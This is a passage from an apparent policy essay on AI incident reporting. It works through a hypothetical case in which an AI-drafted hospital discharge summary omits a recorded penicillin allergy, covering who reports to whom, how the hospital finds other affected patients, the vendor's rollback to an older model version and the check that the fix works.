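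Gailmard and colleagues would start with a much narrower duty to report only clearly defined, severe events, and leave the rest to voluntary reports. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a duty to report everything would produce more than 80 harmless cases for each one that caused major harm. Gailmard and colleagues would also extend existing systems, such as the FDA's, instead of building separate ones for AI. This would save money, but there would still have to be a place to send reports about a drafting tool that isn't a medical device.

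*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that one system can rarely both help people learn from errors and punish those responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages honest reports. It recommends considering separate systems for the two purposes. It also suggests that the ASRS may be a poor model for AI, because AI developers compete fiercely, share little, and have no equivalent of the unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

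These doubts apply less to the professionals who use language models. Doctors, like pilots, have licences to lose and belong to one identifiable profession. It would be sensible to give them a confidential channel, run by a body that can't discipline them, and to place the mandatory duties on hospitals and vendors. In law, a university could run the confidential channel. In finance, FINRA would be a poor choice because it punishes the firms and brokers who would be reporting.

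Dixon and Frase's framework also leaves a gap between reporting and correction. It covers reports to independent outside bodies and excludes the complaints companies collect about their own products. An outside body is better placed to compare products and has less reason to hide its findings, but it can't change a vendor's software. It should therefore send the vendor a copy of every usable report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center similarly passes reports of accidents such as pollution to the agencies responsible.

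An independent investigation agency would be useful for the few faults that affect many organisations. Companies have been more willing to cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, because it has no regulatory power and lets outside experts take part. A fault that caused one allergic reaction would not justify such an investigation, but the same fault in forty hospitals probably would. Shaffer Shane argues in *AI incident reporting* that Britain's lack of an incident reporting system is a gap in its regulation of AI.

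### The missing allergy, from discovery to a checked correction

Suppose the discharge summary carries a reference number, the vendor has kept its logs, and the tool isn't a medical device. A hospital pharmacist treating the patient's reaction to amoxicillin asks why someone with a recorded penicillin allergy received a penicillin. She finds the allergy in the record but not in the summary.

The doctor who signed the summary corrects it that day, sends it to the family doctor and tells the patient. Several reports should follow.

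| From | To | Main contents | Duty in the United States today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | FDA or the drug's manufacturer | The patient, drug and reaction, with a note that an AI-drafted summary omitted the allergy | Voluntary |
| Hospital | Vendor | The reference number, missing item and harm | None, unless the contract requires it |
| Hospital | Patient safety organisation | An analysis of why nobody noticed | Voluntary |
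| Hospital | State health agency | The reaction and its suspected causes | Depends on the state |
| Vendor | Model developer | The model version, a test record that triggers the error, and omission rates | None, unless the contract requires it |
| Developer | Other vendors | The affected version and how to test for the error | None, unless the contract requires it |

The hospital can organise its report to the vendor under CSET's headings. The type of incident is the omission of a recorded drug allergy, and the harm is a severe reaction with two nights in hospital. The technical data are the product's name and the reference number. One patient is known to be affected so far. The circumstances are that a doctor signed the draft and the family doctor relied on it. The report doesn't need the patient's name. The hospital should keep this factual report separate from the analysis it sends to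 the patient safety organisation, so that the analysis's confidentiality doesn't stop the hospital from telling the vendor about the fault.

The hospital then looks for other affected patients. A program compares 4,000 summaries from the past two months with those patients' allergy lists and finds 60 omissions (1.5%). It finds only four in another 4,000 summaries from the two months before that. Staff correct all 64 summaries, starting with patients who are taking or about to start a new medicine. Until the vendor responds, the hospital's doctors write summaries by hand for anyone with a recorded allergy.

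The jump suggests that something changed two months ago. The vendor's log shows that the model received the allergy list and left the allergy out, so the retrieval software was not at fault. The log also shows that the vendor switched to a new version of the model at about that time. The vendor produces 100 drafts from the same input with each version. The new version omits the allergy from 30 drafts and the old version omits it from one. The vendor checks that its current instructions work with the old version, then returns all its customers to that version.

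The rollback is temporary, because the developer will eventually retire the old version. The vendor therefore changes its product to copy the allergy list directly from the record. Before releasing the change, the vendor tests it on summaries for patients without allergies and on summaries with complicated doses.

Other hospitals need to know about the error before that work is finished. The vendor can warn its own customers on the day of the rollback, and each can run the same comparison on its records. Other vendors may have built products on the same model, and the first vendor may not know who they are. The developer knows, because they are its customers. It can tell them which version is affected and send them an invented patient record that triggers the error, so that they can test their products and warn their own hospitals. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download,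 however, it won't know all the users.

A public notice from a regulator would reach hospitals that this chain missed. Gailmard and colleagues describe a precedent in cybersecurity, a pilot in which a US agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, leading them to deal with more than three million of those weaknesses. A regulator could publish a notice about faulty summaries immediately. Security experts often keep a weakness secret until a fix is ready because attackers could exploit it, but nobody would gain by exploiting an allergy missing from a summary. The notice should name the product and model version and give the dates affected, a way to find faulty summaries and a temporary safeguard.

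The hospital checks the permanent fix by comparing every new summary with the allergy list. In the first month, it finds no omissions in 2,000 summaries for patients with allergies, where the earlier rate of 1.5% would have produced about 30. The upper 95% confidence limit for the omission rate is now about 0.15%. Reviewers also read 300 summaries for patients without allergies and find no invented allergies, so the same limit for that error is 1%. The hospital lets its doctors use the tool for all patients again but keeps the automatic comparison running.

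The vendor tells the hospital what caused the error and what it changed, and the hospital passes this on to the patient, the pharmacist and the doctor who signed the summary. The vendor also adds the invented patient record to the tests it runs before every model change.
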